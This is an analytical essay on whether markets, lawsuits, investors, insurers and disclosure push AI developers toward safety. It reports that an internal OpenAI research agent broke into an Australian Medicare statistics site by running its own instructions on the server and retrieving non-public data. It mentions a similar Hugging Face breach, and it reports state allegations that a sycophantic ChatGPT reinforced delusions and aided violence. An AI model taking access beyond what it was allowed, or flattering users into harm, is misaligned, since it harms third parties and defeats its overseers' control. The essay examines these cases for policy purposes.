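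The gap between 4% and 59% shows that a developer can make a capable model that rarely guesses, and that customers have not forced all the leading developers to do so. One possible reason is that the customers who pay most are programmers, who can check a model's work more easily than people who ask about history or medicine.

GPT-6.2 had a poor reception, and OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn. Customers may have started to punish unreliable answers, but the reports of the model's reception do not single out guessing, so they may have disliked it for other reasons.

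### Rare harm and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Customers learn little about a danger that seldom causes an accident. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Over ten years, the careless developer has about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careful one about a 95% chance. Their safety records would probably look identical, so customers would have no reason to pay the careful developer more.

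Harm can also be unlikely for each customer but still affect many people. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in a million of them each year, that would be 1,000 people. Almost all the others would have no complaint, and many would never hear about the victims.

State governments can act for those victims even if most customers are happy. On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. The states say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were better than those of many other AI products.

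The states also say that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If this is true, customers thought ChatGPT was safer than it was, so they could not have put the right pressure on OpenAI.

Penalties might need to be very large to influence a company with as much capital as OpenAI. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. That is about 14% of the $130 billion OpenAI reportedly holds, or the cash it expected to use up in five months of 2026. OpenAI could afford to pay that much, and eight states may well win much less.

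The states are also asking the courts to order safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A court order would limit a company regardless of its wealth.

Legal pressure may be one reason OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida became the first state to sue the company. Parents' complaints and Meta's trial could also explain the timing. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

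Meta and OpenAI have both asked for similar measures across their industries. A company that must make its product safer has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs, so one lawsuit can lead to pressure on the whole industry.

### Harm from models that nobody has bought

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages the government released.

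Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get private data from a health research institute. On 19 June it turned to the Medicare site, found a way to run its own instructions on the server, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was for internal use at OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

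The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

Customers could not have prevented this breach because they were not using the agent and did not know it existed. Services Australia, a victim of the breach, had not bought the agent and so had no purchase to cancel. The main pressure on OpenAI came from the Australian government, which set up a taskforce and is preparing an AI safety law for 2027.

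The case also shows how much outsiders depend on a developer to look for its own mistakes. OpenAI found the breach and reported it, which counts in its favour. But a developer has less reason to search old records if it expects heavy penalties for whatever it finds. A law could reduce this problem by punishing concealed breaches much more severely than promptly reported ones.

The break-in at Hugging Face was the same kind of accident as the Medicare breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main cause was a research model used only inside OpenAI. Supply-driven development may make such accidents more likely, because a developer with enough capital can run powerful models for months before it needs to sell them.

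### What share prices show

Investors could pass on customers' pressure by selling shares in companies whose AI fails. Economists look for this with event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the rest of the market

If a company's shares fall by 3% on a day when similar shares fall by 1%, the abnormal return is −2%.

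Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Investors reacted most to inaccurate AI, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the idea that markets react more strongly to faults that affect paying customers than to faults that harm other people.

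*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average short-term loss of 21% at five American companies. Five companies are too few for a reliable average. If two had lost half their value for unrelated reasons, that alone would produce an average loss of about 20%.

Studies of cyberattacks suggest more caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for increased share price volatility around an incident and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together.

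Changes in rivals' share prices can also distort the results. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that bad news about the chipmaker Intel may raise the share price of its competitor AMD. Suppose the news lowers Intel's share price by 4% and AMD's gain raises an index of chip companies by 1%. Subtracting the index's change from Intel's would put Intel's loss at 5% instead of 4%.

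None of these studies measures how investors punish OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither company had publicly traded shares when Song and colleagues did their work. The losses they found may have fallen on businesses that used AI rather than on its developers. Those businesses would then have a reason to demand better models, but only if they blamed the model for the failure.

### What people would pay for safety

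Most experiments on what people would pay for safer AI concern privacy. In Zou's survey, people chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and data rules. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations, more than half the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription.

People may be less willing to spend real money. Only 32% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had a paid plan, including plans provided by an employer or school. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta) found that privacy affected which chatbots people wanted, but that interest rose sharply when a chatbot was free. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but that users' behaviour did not match their concerns.

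In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a choice, with real money at stake, between a standard basket of goods and a more valuable one personalised by an AI system. The personalised basket was worth 15 coins (30 cents) more, but it required personal data, which might leak and cost the person 30 coins.

When people knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half of them used the AI, no fewer than in a comparison group that faced the same possible loss from a lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred many of them. If the AI needed details such as their age and income, 34% used it, compared with 56% in the lottery group. Vague information about a danger may drive away more of a developer's customers than a precise figure would.

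People then bid for a label that would identify AI systems with no risk of a leak. Those who had used the AI when the risk was 30% bid 17.3 coins on average, though their expected loss was only 9. The researchers see this as strong demand for transparency, but bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would have averaged 15. People in the lottery group bid about as much to avoid their loss, so the bids do not show a special concern for privacy.

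The result was clearer after the researchers told people whether their data had leaked. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. Learning about a breach seems to make people value safety more, so a breach kept secret for three months can't have that effect while it is hidden.

These experiments all test whether people will protect themselves, and none measures what customers would pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack or to make a disaster less likely. Protecting oneself can conflict with protecting others, since a developer might need human reviewers to recognise dangerous misuse, and many customers would pay to avoid such review.

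### Why business buyers may be stricter

The best argument that customers discipline developers is that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which can examine a product much more carefully than a person with a $20 subscription. A company that spends $10 million a year on AI can reasonably spend $200,000 on testing it first. Many of Anthropic's customers can also leave at short notice.

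Businesses that buy AI also put pressure on developers to reduce some harms to third parties. If a bank's AI agent gives a borrower false information, the borrower may sue the bank or complain to a regulator. The bank then has a reason to demand a better model, even though the borrower never dealt with the developer. Insurers may add to this pressure, as they did with factory boilers, because they pay for accidents and can charge careless companies more.

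In the Meta settlement, states obtained both money and product changes from one of the world's richest technology companies, so courts matter even where customers have little choice. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be strongest on widely sold products, and ChatGPT is one.

This gives good reason to expect fewer faults that interrupt a customer's work or expose it to lawsuits, but much less reason to expect protection from models that developers use only internally or from disasters too rare to appear in any customer's tests.

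### How to strengthen customers' pressure

Disclosure would help customers who care about safety but can't judge it. Zou found that people's knowledge of a company's data policy predicted whether they protected their privacy, while their concern about privacy did not. Publishing how often a model guesses could have a similar effect, especially if the figure appeared beside the price.

However, companies may describe their products too favourably. Erlei and colleagues note that Apple's privacy labels sometimes differ from what the labelled apps do. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents from three public databases with the disclosures of the companies that provided or used each system. This method can show whether companies warn about the kinds of harm that happen, but it can't include unreported incidents.

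Purchasing standards would let large buyers act together. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $20 million a year, and each large customer brings in $2 million in yearly profit. One customer's threat to leave would not make the test worthwhile, but the same threat from 20 customers would. Governments could set an example, as the American military did for early chips. Their contracts could also require developers to report accidents with internal models, which ordinary customers never see.

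Insurance could make developers pay regularly for the risk of a rare accident. If a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage, the expected claim is $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk should reduce the yearly premium by about $5 million, so the developer would save money by adopting it if it cost less than that. But insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents to base prices on. One fault in a widely used model could also lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once, so insurers would probably limit what they paid and leave the largest disasters uncovered.

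Liability protects people who never bought the product, if developers expect to pay for enough of the harm they cause. It does less to discourage near misses. The Medicare breach apparently exposed no patient's records, so a court might award very little, even though a more capable agent could do serious damage in the same way. A duty to report such breaches within days would be more useful. If OpenAI had contacted Services Australia when it recorded the breach in August, the agency could have started repairs about four weeks earlier.
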